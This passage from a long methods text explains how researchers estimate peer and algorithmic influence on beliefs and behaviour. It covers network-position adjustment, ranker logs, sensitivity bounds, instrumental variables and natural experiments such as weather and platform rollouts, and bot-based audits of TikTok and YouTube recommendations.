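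Facebook also had six months of records of the behaviour it was studying, but it has no comparable record of what users believed about vaccines. The nearest equivalent would be a survey asking the same people the same question before they were exposed. Surveys cost money, and many users don't answer them.

Even good records help little when the behaviour is new. For links to the websites that had been least popular before the study, every form of adjustment left roughly the same bias, because few users had shared from those sites before. More than 58% of exposures involved the most popular tenth of websites, so the overall result mainly reflects familiar sources. A researcher studying a new rumour would face the same lack of sharing history.

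Adjustment also doesn't work equally well for everything on the same platform. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2016) compared observational methods with 12 advertising experiments on Facebook, covering 435 million observations. Matching and other adjustments often failed to reproduce the experimental results. Advertising systems favour users who are predicted to buy, and there may be no record that tracks interest in a product as closely as past sharing tracks interest in a website. Without an experiment, a researcher wouldn't know whether a new study was more like the link-sharing case or the advertising one.

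### Inferring hidden traits from the network

When nobody has recorded the relevant trait, the network may still contain information about it. Shalizi and Thomas conjectured that researchers could sometimes use this information, and Shalizi and McFowland later proved that they can for certain kinds of network.

In the bridge example, people befriend only those who share their taste for thrills, so the network splits into separate clusters. A researcher who had never thought of thrill-seeking could still sort people by cluster and compare Ian only with others in his own. This removes the misleading gap between 68% and 32%, because Ian's chance of jumping is 80% in a thrill-seeking cluster and 20% in the other kind, whether or not Joey jumped last year.

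Real clusters overlap, so the researcher has to estimate who belongs where. Shalizi and McFowland use a model of the form

Ian's behaviour next year = constant + α × (Ian's behaviour now) + β × (his friends' behaviour now, added up) + γ × (Ian's position in the network) + noise,

where β is peer influence. The researcher estimates everyone's position from the pattern of ties and puts the estimates into the regression. Any errors in the estimated positions can bias β.

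They prove that, for two kinds of network, the bias these errors cause in β shrinks to zero as the network grows. In a *stochastic block model*, each person belongs to one of several communities, and the chance of a tie between two people depends only on their communities. The probability of placing anyone in the wrong community falls exponentially as the network grows, and the bias falls with it. In a *latent space model*, each person has a location in an abstract space, and people who are closer together are more likely to be tied. The bias shrinks more slowly in this model.

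The proofs depend on strong assumptions. The network must follow one of these models exactly, and the researcher must know which one, along with the number of communities or the geometry of the space. Ties must not change during the study. The influences on behaviour must add up rather than interact. Shalizi and McFowland also point out that no known method can recover a hidden trait that is partly categorical and partly continuous. At any given network size, the bias can still be large if the hidden trait affects behaviour strongly enough.

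Perhaps the hardest assumption to accept is that each lasting trait that affects behaviour is either fully reflected in a person's position or unrelated to it. Pat and Lee became friends because of their injuries, but the injuries might explain only one of each person's fifty friendships and have almost no effect on the wider network. Ian's position might mainly reflect where he went to school, and only slightly his distrust of doctors. Controlling for his position would then remove only some of the homophily.

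*Using Embeddings for Causal Estimation of Peer Influence in Social Networks* (Cristali and Veitch, 2022) avoids assuming a particular model of the network. It uses an *embedding*, a list of numbers for each person that a learning algorithm chooses to predict both who is tied to whom and how people behave. The numbers don't need to capture the hidden trait completely, but they must capture enough of it that a person's ties give no further information about the outcome once the researcher knows the person's numbers and what the person's friends did. The numbers must also depend only on the person's own traits, and positivity must hold. Cristali and Veitch give reasons to expect that embeddings meet these conditions, but acknowledge that there is "no firm guarantee" for any particular method.

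They tested the approach on about 70,000 users of Pokec, a Slovakian social network, joined by 1.3 million links. The network was real, but they simulated the behaviour, making it depend on one trait that they hid from the analysis. In one set of tests the true peer effect was 1. With strong confounding by the district where users lived, an unadjusted regression gave 7.40, a regression based on estimated communities gave 5.28, and the embedding method gave 1.17. With age as the hidden trait, the estimates were 4.90, 4.20 and 1.11. Without confounding, the embedding method could do slightly worse than no adjustment. In the district case it gave 0.84, while the unadjusted regression gave 0.99.

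Another test simulated vaccinations with no peer influence at all. The embedding estimates were 0.09, 0.11 and 0.22 for the three hidden traits tried, so some spurious influence remained. The results are encouraging, but each test used a single hidden trait with three levels. Real distrust of doctors may have several components, only some of which affect friendships. The method also doesn't yet provide valid confidence intervals.

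More recent work deals with badly measured networks, such as those missing ties because people forgot to name some of their friends. Hayes and Levin (2026), in *Estimating peer effects in noisy, low-rank networks via network smoothing*, replace the recorded ties with the tie strengths predicted from each pair's estimated positions. They show that in large networks of a suitable kind, this gives the same estimate of peer influence as the true ties would. The estimated positions also control for homophily.

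Estimating positions requires plenty of ties, but their analysis shows that if everyone has very many friends, the average behaviour of a person's friends becomes almost perfectly predictable from the person's own position. This leaves little independent variation from which to estimate influence. Hayes and Levin describe such an effect as identifiable but inestimable. One case in which influence can still be estimated is when people differ enough in how many ties they have.

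Liu (2026), in *Identification and Estimation of Treatment Effects from Network Data*, considers whether researchers should treat the observed network as given, using the example of U-Bridge, a service that lets people in Ugandan villages text local officials anonymously. Of 3,018 residents surveyed in 16 villages, 135 had adopted it. If researchers take the ties as given, they can estimate the effect of having two friends who use the service only for people with at least two ties, who are older and more often village leaders. Liu instead averages over the networks that might have formed. This extends the estimate to people with few ties by drawing on similar people who did have two such friends.

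This adjustment requires a record of every trait that affects both ties and political participation, but under latent homophily some of those traits are unrecorded. Liu's application relaxes the requirement by adding positions inferred from the network, but supports that step with an informal argument rather than a proof.

### What a ranker's logs can show

A ranker's operator can log every input the ranker uses to choose a post. Ian's distrust of doctors can affect the choice only through those inputs, such as his past clicks. So among users with identical inputs, any remaining variation in what the ranker shows is unrelated to their hidden traits.

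The researcher may not need the inputs if the platform logs the probability that the ranker would show each post to each user. In the two-group example from the previous section, this probability was 80% in one group and 20% in the other. A researcher who can't see the groups can weight each user by one divided by the probability of what happened to that user, whether exposure or non-exposure. The 240 exposed believers with an 80% chance of exposure then count as 300 (240 ÷ 0.8), and the 20 with a 20% chance count as 100 (20 ÷ 0.2). That makes 400 believers in a weighted total of 1,000, or 40%. Among the unexposed, the 60 believers with a 20% chance of non-exposure count as 300, and the 80 with an 80% chance count as 100, which again makes 40%. The weighted comparison correctly shows no effect, since the content had none in this example.

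This works only because the ranker's choices were partly random. Many rankers score each post and show the highest-scoring ones, so identical inputs always produce identical feeds. If the ranker had shown the content to everyone in the first group and no one in the second, belief would be 60% among exposed users and 20% among the rest. Weighting could not help, because the first group would have no unexposed users. The data would be consistent with the content having no effect, but also with it raising belief in the first group from 20% to 60%. Logging more inputs doesn't solve this, because a more complete log better predicts who saw what, which leaves fewer exposed and unexposed users who are otherwise comparable.

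A platform can restore positivity by adding a small random element to its ranking and logging the resulting probabilities. But if the random element is very small, the estimates will be imprecise, because someone who sees a post that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing has to represent a thousand people.

Effects over longer periods are harder to measure. Monday's posts affect what a user clicks on, and those clicks affect Tuesday's posts. If a researcher compares users who have the same click history at the end of a month, the comparison will leave out any part of the feed's effect that passed through those clicks. The researcher can avoid this by weighting each day's choice according to its probability at the time. But if the ranker chose between two options with equal probability every day for 30 days, any particular sequence had a chance of about one in a billion, and almost no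 users will have received the one the researcher wants to study. Logs are therefore much better suited to measuring the effect of one post or one session than the effect of a year on a platform.

Users also choose what to read. A log can show that a post appeared on Ian's screen, and researchers can use the ranker's probabilities to estimate the effect of putting it there. Those probabilities aren't enough to estimate the effect of reading the post, because people who stop to read an anti-vaccine post differ from people who scroll past. Ian may also find the same claims through a search, a private group or another app.

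A complete log is also hard to build in practice because it has to cover every stage that selects and filters posts, and a feed usually has several. Even a perfect log records only exposure, so researchers still have to ask users what they believe.

A chatbot's operator can keep a similar record, since the input consists of the conversation's text and any stored information about the user. Chatbots usually generate answers with some randomness, so two people who type the same question can receive different replies. Comparing those people would avoid the problem that worried users ask more worried questions. But few people type exactly the same thing. The possible replies to a given question may also all lean the same way, and then positivity fails again.

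### How strong an unrecorded trait would have to be

If some confounding remains, researchers can ask how much it would take to explain away a result. They assume a limit on the strength of the hidden trait and calculate the range of effects that fits the data. Earlier versions of this method for social networks needed restrictive assumptions. Shalizi and McFowland note that VanderWeele's bounds require a hidden trait with only two values, while those of Ver Steeg and Galstyan require that people's tendency to change their behaviour stays the same over time.

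Clark (2026), in *Sensitivity Bounds and Conservative Inference for Contagion under Latent Homophily*, uses a simpler formula, which Ding and VanderWeele developed for confounding in general. It depends on two numbers. The first, *a*, is how many times likelier the outcome is in the most susceptible hidden group than in the least susceptible, with exposure held fixed. The second, *b*, is the largest factor by which any hidden group is over-represented in one set of people compared with another. The bias in comparing the two sets can be at most

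B(a, b) = ab / (a + b − 1).

To see why, suppose the hidden groups have risks between *m* and *am*, the average risk among the exposed is *M*, and no group is more than *b* times as common among the exposed as in the whole population. Then at least 1/*b* of the population has the same mix of groups as the exposed, with average risk *M*, and the rest has a risk of at least *m*. The population's average risk is therefore at least *M*/*b* + *m*(1 − 1/*b*). The ratio of *M* to this lower bound is greatest when *M* reaches its maximum, *am*, where it equals B(*a*, *b*). If *a* or *b* is 1, there is no bias. The bias never exceeds *a*, however large *b* becomes.

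Both exposed and unexposed people may differ from the population of interest, so the researcher divides the observed risk ratio by two such factors:

smallest possible effect = observed ratio ÷ [B(a₁, b₁) × B(a₀, b₀)].

Clark's formula is for pairs of friends, but it also applies to users and a ranker. In the two-group example, 52% of exposed users and 28% of unexposed users were believers, a ratio of 1.86. Belief was three times as common in the first group as in the second, so *a* is 3 for both factors. The first group made up 80% of exposed users but 50% of all users, so b₁ = 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. It made up 20% of unexposed users, so b₀ = 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. These values give B(3, 1.6) = 1.33 and B(3, 2.5) = 1.67, so the lower bound is 1.86 ÷ (1.33 × 1.67) = 0.84.

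Since 0.84 is below 1, the researcher can't rule out that the content had no effect, which is true in this example. The bound falls somewhat below 1 because it allows for the worst arrangement of hidden groups that fits the two numbers.

A real researcher couldn't see the hidden groups, so they would have to supply *a* and *b* from other knowledge. If they thought that belief could differ between the groups by at most a factor of two, the lower bound would be 1.06, and they would wrongly conclude that the content had spread the belief. The calculation makes this assumption explicit, so critics can dispute the number, but it doesn't test whether the assumption is true.

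Clark applies the method to the American bank rescue of 2008. On 29 September the House of Representatives rejected the rescue by 228 votes to 205. Four days later it passed an amended version by 263 to 171, with 58 members switching from no to yes. Colleagues who had voted yes the first time might have swayed some of them. Clark looks at members who initially voted no, and treats two members as connected if one had cosponsored the other's bill. Only non-commemorative bills with fewer than ten cosponsors count.

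In connected pairs, such members voted yes the second time in 28.8% of cases if the colleague had voted yes the first time and 22.6% if the colleague had voted no. Adjusting for both members' parties narrowed the gap to 27.3% against 23.7%, a ratio of about 1.15. Members of the same party might still share an ideology or have similar constituents. To allow for such hidden traits, Clark assumed one that was a quarter as strong as party, then half as strong, then equally strong.

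| Assumed strength of the hidden trait | Lower bound on the ratio | 95% confidence limit for that bound |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden trait | 1.155 | 1.039 |
| Mild (a quarter as strong as party) | 1.131 | 1.018 |
| Moderate (half as strong) | 1.079 | 0.971 |
| Strong (as strong as party) | 0.947 | 0.852 |

The evidence for contagion holds only if confounding is mild, because with a moderate hidden trait the confidence limit falls below 1. Clark thinks a hidden trait as strong as party is very unlikely but regards both the mild and moderate cases as reasonable, so we can't tell from the data whether votes spread between colleagues. Clark also acknowledges that measuring the benchmark from the same votes violates the method's formal requirement that limits be chosen in advance.

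The bounds cover only hidden traits that stay fixed between the two observations. They would not cover a legislator whose ideology was shifting that week, or the man who had begun to doubt a vaccine before he joined the group. This seriously limits their use in research on belief change, where people's views may already have been changing when the exposure began.

Cautious correction also reduces statistical power. In Clark's simulations of 250 people, when the hidden trait strongly affected behaviour, an uncorrected test found contagion in about 32% of cases where there was none. Dividing by the bias factor reduced this to zero, but the corrected test then detected real contagion only 2% of the time. Its detection rate was 29% when the trait had a moderate effect on behaviour and 68% when the trait had no effect.

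## Instrumental variables and natural experiments

Adjustment and bounds both leave researchers guessing about traits that nobody recorded. Researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by using something that was decided by chance. During the Vietnam War, the United States drafted young men by lottery. Men who expected low wages were more likely to volunteer, so comparing veterans' later pay with other men's would have mixed the effects of service with the reasons for enlisting. But a man's prospects did not affect his lottery number, so the economist Joshua Angrist used the numbers to estimate how service affected earnings. Aral and Nicolaides (2017) give this example in *Exercise contagion in a global social network* before applying the same idea to runners.

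The lottery number is an *instrument* because it changes exposure (here, military service), affects the outcome only through exposure, and shares no cause with the outcome. In a *natural experiment*, the variation comes from something outside the researcher's control, such as the weather or a company's launch schedule.

### Four conditions

Suppose a platform picks half its users at random and suggests that they join a group full of anti-vaccine posts. Researchers want to know how joining affects distrust of the vaccine. They can use the suggestion as an instrument for joining if four conditions hold.

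*Relevance* means the suggestion changes how many people join. *Independence* means the suggestion shares no cause with distrust, which random selection guarantees. *Exclusion* means the suggestion affects distrust only by getting people to join. This would fail if the group had a name like "What Your Doctor Hides" and the name alone made people suspicious. *Monotonicity* means the suggestion never keeps out anyone who would otherwise have joined. *Instrumental variables for implementation science* uses the term "defiers" for people who do the opposite of what the instrument assigns, and monotonicity rules them out. Baker (2020) reports in *Latent class instrumental variables and the monotonicity assumption* that Baker and Lindeman introduced this condition independently of Imbens and Angrist.

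Researchers can check relevance by counting who joins, but they usually have to argue for exclusion using what they know about the case. Most disputes over instruments are about exclusion.

### The Wald ratio

Without defiers, there are three kinds of user. Always-takers join whether or not they get the suggestion, never-takers don't join either way, and compliers join only if they get it. Write Z = 1 for users who got the suggestion, A = 1 for users who joined, Y for distrust and *p* for the share of compliers. Random selection puts the same mix of users in both halves. By exclusion, the suggestion makes no difference to the distrust of always-takers or never-takers, so any difference between the halves comes from compliers:

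E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] = p × (average effect of joining on compliers).

The left side is the *intention-to-treat effect*, the average effect of being assigned the suggestion. The two halves also differ in how many people join, again only because of compliers, so E[A | Z = 1] − E[A | Z = 0] = p. Dividing the first difference by the second gives the *Wald ratio*:

effect on compliers = (E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) ÷ (E[A | Z = 1] − E[A | Z = 0]).

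The result is the *complier average causal effect*. The same calculation works for a randomized experiment in which some people ignore their assignment. The table gives an invented example.

| Kind of user | Share of users | Distrust with the suggestion | Distrust without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 10% | 80 | 80 |
| Compliers | 20% | 70 | 65 |
| Never-takers | 70% | 40 | 40 |
| All users | 100% | 50 (30% join) | 49 (10% join) |

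The ratio is (50 − 49) ÷ (0.30 − 0.10) = 5, which is the true effect on compliers. A researcher who instead compared everyone who joined with everyone who didn't would find averages of 75 and about 43, a gap of 32 points.

The 5-point effect applies to the compliers, who are a fifth of the users. *Regression Discontinuity for Causal Effect Estimation in Epidemiology* warns that such an estimate generalizes only to a group that researchers can't identify, because someone who joined after getting the suggestion may be a complier or an always-taker. In this example the always-takers are the most distrustful users, and the ratio doesn't measure how joining affected them. The data would look the same whether joining raised their distrust from 60 to 80 or left it at 80.

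Small breaches of exclusion can greatly distort the estimate. If the group's name raised every user's distrust by half a point, the difference between the halves would be 1.5 and the ratio 7.5. Dividing by 0.2 multiplies the error by five, and an instrument that changed joining by only one percentage point would multiply it by a hundred.

Defiers can even reverse the sign of the estimate. Suppose that 25% of users are compliers, whose distrust rises by 5 points if they join, and 5% are defiers, whose distrust rises by 30. The ratio is (0.25 × 5 − 0.05 × 30) ÷ 0.20 = −1.25, even though joining makes both groups more distrustful.

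Researchers who doubt monotonicity can estimate only the intention-to-treat effect. As *Reading and conducting instrumental variable studies* explains, this is a valid test of whether the exposure has any effect and needs the fewest assumptions, but it doesn't measure the size of the exposure's effect.

### Rain in a friend's city

*Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) used rain to study whether moods spread on Facebook. Suppose Joey and Ian are Facebook friends in different cities. Rain in Joey's city may make him gloomier, and his mood doesn't affect the weather. If Ian's posts also turn gloomier while his own city is dry, Joey's posts may be the reason.

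"Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks" (Coviello et al., 2014) studied English-speaking Facebook users in the 100 largest American cities on 1,180 days between 2009 and 2012, using software to count posts containing positive or negative emotion words. A rainy day cut positive posts by about 1.2% and raised negative posts by about as much. Using only this rain-driven variation, the study estimated that each additional positive post led the person's friends to write 1.75 more positive posts, and each additional negative post led them to write 1.29 more negative ones. By its estimate, a rainy day in New York produced about 1,500 extra negative posts there and 700 elsewhere.

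Friends often live near each other and get the same rain, so the main analysis used only days when the user's own city was dry. The result was similar on wet days. Friends' future weather had no significant effect on today's posts, and controlling for how often people wrote about the weather made little difference to the result.

But rain changes more about Joey than his posts. He may stay indoors, phone Ian to complain or cancel a visit, and Ian may then write something gloomy without having read Joey's posts. The size of the estimates is also a reason for caution. If each positive post produced 1.75 more, and each of those did the same, the number of positive posts would grow without limit. Either the effect fades after the first step or rain also affects friends in ways other than through posts. Coviello and colleagues point out, however, that an experiment on voting found an even larger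 ratio of indirect to direct effects, about four to one.

Weather's popularity as an instrument is itself a problem. If rain affects both turnout and income, a researcher who uses it to study the effect of one has to explain why the other doesn't matter. Mellon's *Rain, rain, go away* reviewed 289 studies and identified 194 potential violations of the exclusion restriction. According to Poliscidata's summary of the article, plausible direct effects of weather are often large enough to overturn published results. Studies of friends in different cities avoid some of these problems, since the rain doesn't fall on the person whose outcome they measure, but it can still change the friend in ways other than the one being studied, and those changes may affect that person too.

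### Weather and running

Aral and Nicolaides studied about 1.1 million people whose fitness trackers automatically shared every run with their friends on the network. Over five years these people ran more than 350 million kilometres. People run less when it is wet, very cold or very hot, so the weather in a friend's city serves as an instrument for how much that friend runs.

Finding pairs of cities with unrelated weather was difficult. Chicago's weather tends to be unrelated to Boston's on the same day, but it predicts Boston's weather the next day. Researchers can therefore use a Chicago runner's weather to help measure the runner's influence on a friend in Boston that day, but not the next. Aral and Nicolaides selected between 600,000 and 1.2 million pairs of friends, depending on the analysis.

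An extra kilometre run by friends led a person to run about 0.3 kilometres more that day, and the effect shrank over the following days. Regressions that controlled for recorded traits but didn't use the weather overstated influence by 72–81%. The weather was a strong instrument, and two checks found no effect where none should exist: friends' future runs didn't predict how far a person ran today, and unconnected people didn't influence each other.

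The exclusion restriction is again the weakest point. Aral and Nicolaides used the weather to estimate separately how friends' distance, pace, running time and calories burned influence a runner. Bad weather can change all four at once. If a runner responds mainly to how fast a friend runs, the estimate for distance includes some of the effect of pace.

The compliers are people who skip a run in bad weather, and those who run in any weather may influence their friends differently. The study also found that less active runners influenced more active ones but not the reverse, so the 0.3 estimate could be quite different for another mix of friends. The method works only for friends in different cities, which leaves out running partners.

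### Encouraging a person's friends

A platform can create an instrument by randomizing its interface instead of relying on natural variation such as rainfall. For three weeks in 2012, Facebook randomly varied how a user's posts appeared to friends. The versions differed in whether an empty comment box was already open under the post or the friend had to click first, and in whether earlier comments were displayed or only counted. Eckles, Kizilcec and Bakshy (2016), in *Estimating peer effects in networks with peer encouragement designs*, used this variation to measure how receiving comments and likes affected 48.9 million users.

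The design makes exclusion fairly plausible, because the user whose behaviour was measured never saw the change. Exclusion is often a problem when researchers encourage people directly. For instance, parents encouraged to watch *Sesame Street* with their children may also change other parts of their parenting.

The changes increased the feedback users received by only 0.2–1.3%, which is why the study needed so many users. Receiving 10% more feedback led people to write 0.7% more posts and to give others 1.1% more likes and comments. Estimates of these effects that ignored the random assignment were 317–498% larger. For people's replies on their own posts, however, these estimates were too small, by 36% for comments and 68% for likes. Observational estimates of peer influence therefore aren't always upper bounds, although some of the gap may arise because the two methods measure effects on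 different people.

Compliers in this experiment are users whose friends comment more when commenting takes one less click. Eckles and colleagues argue that this is often the right group to study, since designers choose between small changes of this kind. That is a good reason for a designer, but a regulator who wants to know how ten years of likes and comments have affected people's opinions needs to measure the effect of a much larger difference in feedback, which the effect of a 1% increase may not predict well.

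Eckles and colleagues expected one of their assumptions to fail, namely that users didn't affect one another. An open comment box takes up room on a friend's screen, so other people's posts get less attention. The effect on posting remained statistically significant even when they allowed friends' assignments to have a substantial effect. In other applications, the encouragement itself can spread. *Peer Encouragement Designs in Causal Inference with Partial Interference* (2016) therefore requires each encouragement to be private, so that it changes only its recipient's behaviour.

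A platform could adapt the design to beliefs by making it easier for Joey to comment on Ian's posts about vaccines and then surveying Ian. However, an instrument that changes the number of comments doesn't control their content. If the people who comment only when it is easy are less opinionated, the survey would measure the influence of their milder comments.

### Random contact suggestions

LinkedIn has randomly varied whom it suggests as contacts. A 2015 experiment covered more than 4 million members, and a larger set in 2019 covered more than 16 million, who formed about 2 billion new connections. Some versions of the algorithm led members to form more ties with people who shared few of their contacts, while others led them to form more ties with people who shared many. Members chose which suggestions to accept, so the randomly assigned version of the algorithm is an instrument for the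 ties they formed.

The outcome was whether a tie led to a job. LinkedIn counted this as happening when a member joined a company where a contact had worked at least a year earlier, and the two had been connected for at least a year. Closer contacts appeared more useful in simple correlations, but with the instrument, moderately weak ties helped people move jobs the most. Sharing more contacts raised the chance of a job up to about ten shared contacts, then lowered it. Hidden differences between people had therefore made the correlations misleading about both which kind of tie helps and how much.

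LinkedIn's versions didn't alter job recommendations or job searches, and members posted and messaged at about the same rate in each, which supports exclusion. Interference is a greater concern because each tie involves two members. If Joey's version prompts him to invite Ian first, the experiment attributes their tie to Joey, even if Ian was about to invite him. The number of invitations that members received didn't differ between versions, which suggests that such cases had little effect.

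The same instrument could help measure effects on beliefs, because it gives Ian new contacts for reasons unrelated to his distrust of doctors. Researchers would have to survey members in each version. But a new contact, such as Joey, may persuade Ian directly, and Joey's posts may also enter Ian's feed, where the ranker can learn from them what Ian will click on. The instrument would measure the combined effect. Separating Joey's influence from the feed's would require a second source of random variation, for instance in whether Joey's posts appear.

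### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until it became available to the public in September 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combined the launch dates at 775 colleges with a large survey of student health. It compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that did not have it yet. This method, *difference-in-differences*, removes any fixed difference between colleges. It assumes *parallel trends*, meaning students' mental health would have changed by the same amount in both groups of colleges without Facebook.

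Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues equate this to a rise of two percentage points in the share of students with depression, from 25%. The 0.085 estimate covers all students, including those who never opened an account. Facebook may have affected those students too, for instance if their friends arranged parties on it. Such spillovers would violate the exclusion restriction, so the effect of having an account can't be reliably estimated with the Wald ratio, which would divide 0.085 by roughly 0.86 because the first hundred colleges had about 86 accounts for every 100 undergraduates by September 2005. The undivided figure is more useful for judging the effect on a whole campus.

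Facebook did not launch at colleges in random order. In *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), Dean Eckles notes that it began with elite universities, gave priority to places where a rival might appear and reached many community colleges last. Students at the earliest colleges already had worse mental health, by about as much as the estimated effect. Leaving out either the first or the last group of colleges makes the result statistically insignificant. Without the first group, the estimate falls to 0.059 (standard error 0.040).

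A difference in starting rates can bias a difference-in-differences estimate even when the same trend affects both groups. Suppose 30% of students at one college are depressed and 20% at another, and a national trend raises both rates by a tenth, to 33% and 22%. The estimate would count the first college's extra one-point rise as an effect of whatever arrived there in the meantime.

Braghieri and colleagues found no clear difference in trends before Facebook arrived. They replied to Eckles that leaving out the first group could also bias the estimate downwards, because the effects seemed larger among students at high risk and those exposed for longer. They also compared students surveyed at the same college and time who had been exposed to Facebook there for different lengths of time because they entered college in different years. This comparison doesn't require parallel trends between colleges.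 Eckles accepts that the estimates with and without the first group may not really differ, but he thinks the high baseline risk is a reason to doubt parallel trends. The study is still stronger evidence than a correlation between screen time and depression, but its main result depends heavily on the assumption that, without Facebook, students' mental health would have followed similar trends at places like Harvard and at community colleges.

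Braghieri and colleagues also found that Facebook changed students' beliefs about their peers' social lives. It shifted their beliefs about how much other students drank but not about their use of other drugs, which fits what people were posting at the time. However, Facebook had no content feed in 2004, so the estimates compare having a social network with having none and can't isolate the effect of a ranking algorithm.

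### What might serve for chatbots

For chatbots, a researcher could look for events that change how much people use them without otherwise changing what they believe. The table lists four candidates.

| Source of variation | Compliers | What else might change beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| An outage | People who would have used the chatbot in those hours | Lost help with work |
| A national ban | People who don't get round the block | News coverage of the ban, and anything else happening in that country |
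| A staggered release | People who use the chatbot as soon as they can | Launch publicity, and events in places still waiting |
| Free subscriptions given out by lottery | People who use it more because it is free | Money saved and better results at work |

The petition site Change.org staggered its release of an AI tool for drafting petitions, giving it to users in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) found that access changed the style of petitions but not their success. The study measured the effect of access, an intention-to-treat effect, and its main comparison depended on Australia alone. Australians voted in a national referendum two weeks into the comparison, which might have changed what people petitioned about, but a second analysis that didn't depend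 on Australia gave consistent results.

When a chatbot becomes available almost everywhere at once, no country is left for comparison. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) compared words instead. For each word that ChatGPT favours, the study built a comparison from words that people had used in similar ways before ChatGPT's release. The hardest assumption to justify was that the release hadn't affected the comparison words too, so the study left out close synonyms and words that ChatGPT unusually favours or avoids. Finding unaffected comparisons would be harder with beliefs, because they depend on one another. If a chatbot reassures someone about one vaccine, they may come to trust others, including any that the researcher had chosen for comparison.

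In spring 2023 Italy blocked ChatGPT. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found a large but brief fall in output and attributed the recovery to Italians getting around the block. This weakens the ban as an instrument, since many people's exposure hardly changed. After the first few days, the compliers were therefore mostly people who couldn't get around the block or didn't bother to. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) used the same ban to study programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub, separating newer accounts from older ones. It repeated the analysis for the same season a year earlier to check whether the method would find an effect without a ban.

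These four studies used petitions, speech and work output, which all leave records even when no researcher is collecting data. Beliefs usually leave no such record, so to study them using a sudden ban or outage, researchers would need to have been surveying the same people about their beliefs before the ban or outage began.

### An outage and the exclusion condition

An outage is probably the most tempting of these events, since it switches the chatbot off for everyone and users can't easily get round it. Suppose an afternoon's outage cuts the share of people who ask a chatbot about a vaccine that day from 12% to 2%, and that these conversations would have lowered their distrust by 3 points on average. The lost conversations therefore raise average distrust by 0.3 points. But the outage also leaves people without help at work, and some answer the evening's survey in a bad mood. If this adds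 another 0.2 points, the total difference is 0.5. A researcher who divides that by the 10-percentage-point fall in use would conclude that the conversations lower distrust by 5 points.

People may also turn to other sources during the outage. If someone who meant to ask the chatbot about a vaccine uses a search engine instead, exclusion still holds. The study then measures the chatbot's effect compared with the search engine, not with getting no information at all, and that may be exactly the comparison a regulator wants. Exclusion fails if someone who only wanted help with a spreadsheet looks for it on a forum and happens to read a post about vaccines that changes their beliefs. The outage has then changed those beliefs without changing any chatbot conversation about vaccines.

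Researchers can test for some of these problems. If people use the chatbot only for work, their views on vaccines should not change during an outage, so any change among them suggests an effect of bad moods or of what they happened to read elsewhere. An outage of some other office tool would show how much losing help with work affects survey answers. Neither test would help if the service had failed because a major news story sent millions of people to it at once. The story could change beliefs by itself, and independence would then fail along with exclusion.

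Even a perfectly timed outage would let researchers measure only the effect of losing a few hours of conversation. Beliefs can outlast the exposure that caused them, so they may change little from the day before the outage to the day of it, even if the previous year's conversations had a large influence.

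## Audits of what an algorithm shows people

A ranking algorithm can change beliefs only by changing what people see. Researchers measure that change with an *audit*, in which they present a system with different users or settings and record what it shows. Most auditors work outside the company that runs the system and can't inspect its data or trained models, so they can study only its outputs.

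Suppose 10 in every hundred posts from the accounts Ian follows are against vaccines. A chronological feed would show him those 10, but the platform's ranked feed shows him 13, so the algorithm adds 3 to the 10 that come from his choice of accounts. An audit can estimate the 3, but it can't measure algorithmic influence, which is a change in belief. Ian might believe the extra posts, scroll past them or get angry at them. If an audit found that both feeds showed him the same posts in the same order, though, it could rule out the possibility that switching between them changed his mind.

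*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) compared the stated interests, recommendation lists and clicks of a news app's users over six months. The article a user clicked was in that day's recommendation list about 11% of the time, compared with the 9% expected from the pool of candidate articles. Many clicks came through other parts of the app, such as headlines, search and notifications. Park concludes that stated interests, exposure and clicks can't be used in place of one another.

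### Automated accounts with scripted tastes

One way to audit a platform is to open new accounts and give each of them an artificial taste. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, did this with accounts that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Their preprint, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), sets out the procedure:

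1. Each week they created 21 accounts: nine Democratic, nine Republican and three neutral.
2. On the first day, each partisan account watched up to 400 videos favourable to its party or hostile to the other. The neutral accounts skipped this step.
3. For the next six days, every account watched whatever TikTok's For You page served, ten videos at a time, with an hour's pause between batches to avoid detection.
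4. Three language models labelled the recommended videos from their transcripts, and the majority label counted. Only 23% of the videos had transcripts, but the partisan mix was similar in a sample of those without.

Of 567 runs, 323 were complete enough to use, and these contained more than 280,000 recommendations. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did from theirs. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side than Republican accounts did, most of it attacks on Democrats.

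The gaps remained after Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for engagement measures such as likes and comments, which suggests that Republican videos being more popular doesn't fully explain them. The researchers also considered a hidden measure of engagement that TikTok might use. To explain the gaps, the parties' videos would have to differ on that measure by 98 times as much as they differed in likes. This is less convincing if the difference in likes was tiny, since 98 times a tiny difference may not be large.

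The scripts make the accounts comparable but also unlike people. A real Democrat might swipe past attacks on Democrats, and TikTok might then show fewer such attacks.

### Bots that copy a real user

Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, gave bots the viewing histories of real users instead of scripted ones. Several bots watched each user's videos in the same order, so that YouTube had the same viewing record for each bot. One bot then watched what the user had watched next. The others, the *counterfactual bots*, ignored the user's later choices and followed only recommendations, using a fixed rule such as always playing the top video in the sidebar.

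On average, the counterfactual bots watched less partisan material than the bots that kept copying the user. The difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of partisan videos, so these users were choosing more partisan material than YouTube would have played them. In a second test, bots with partisan histories switched to moderate videos. The sidebar stopped reflecting their partisan history after about 30 videos, while the homepage adjusted more slowly.

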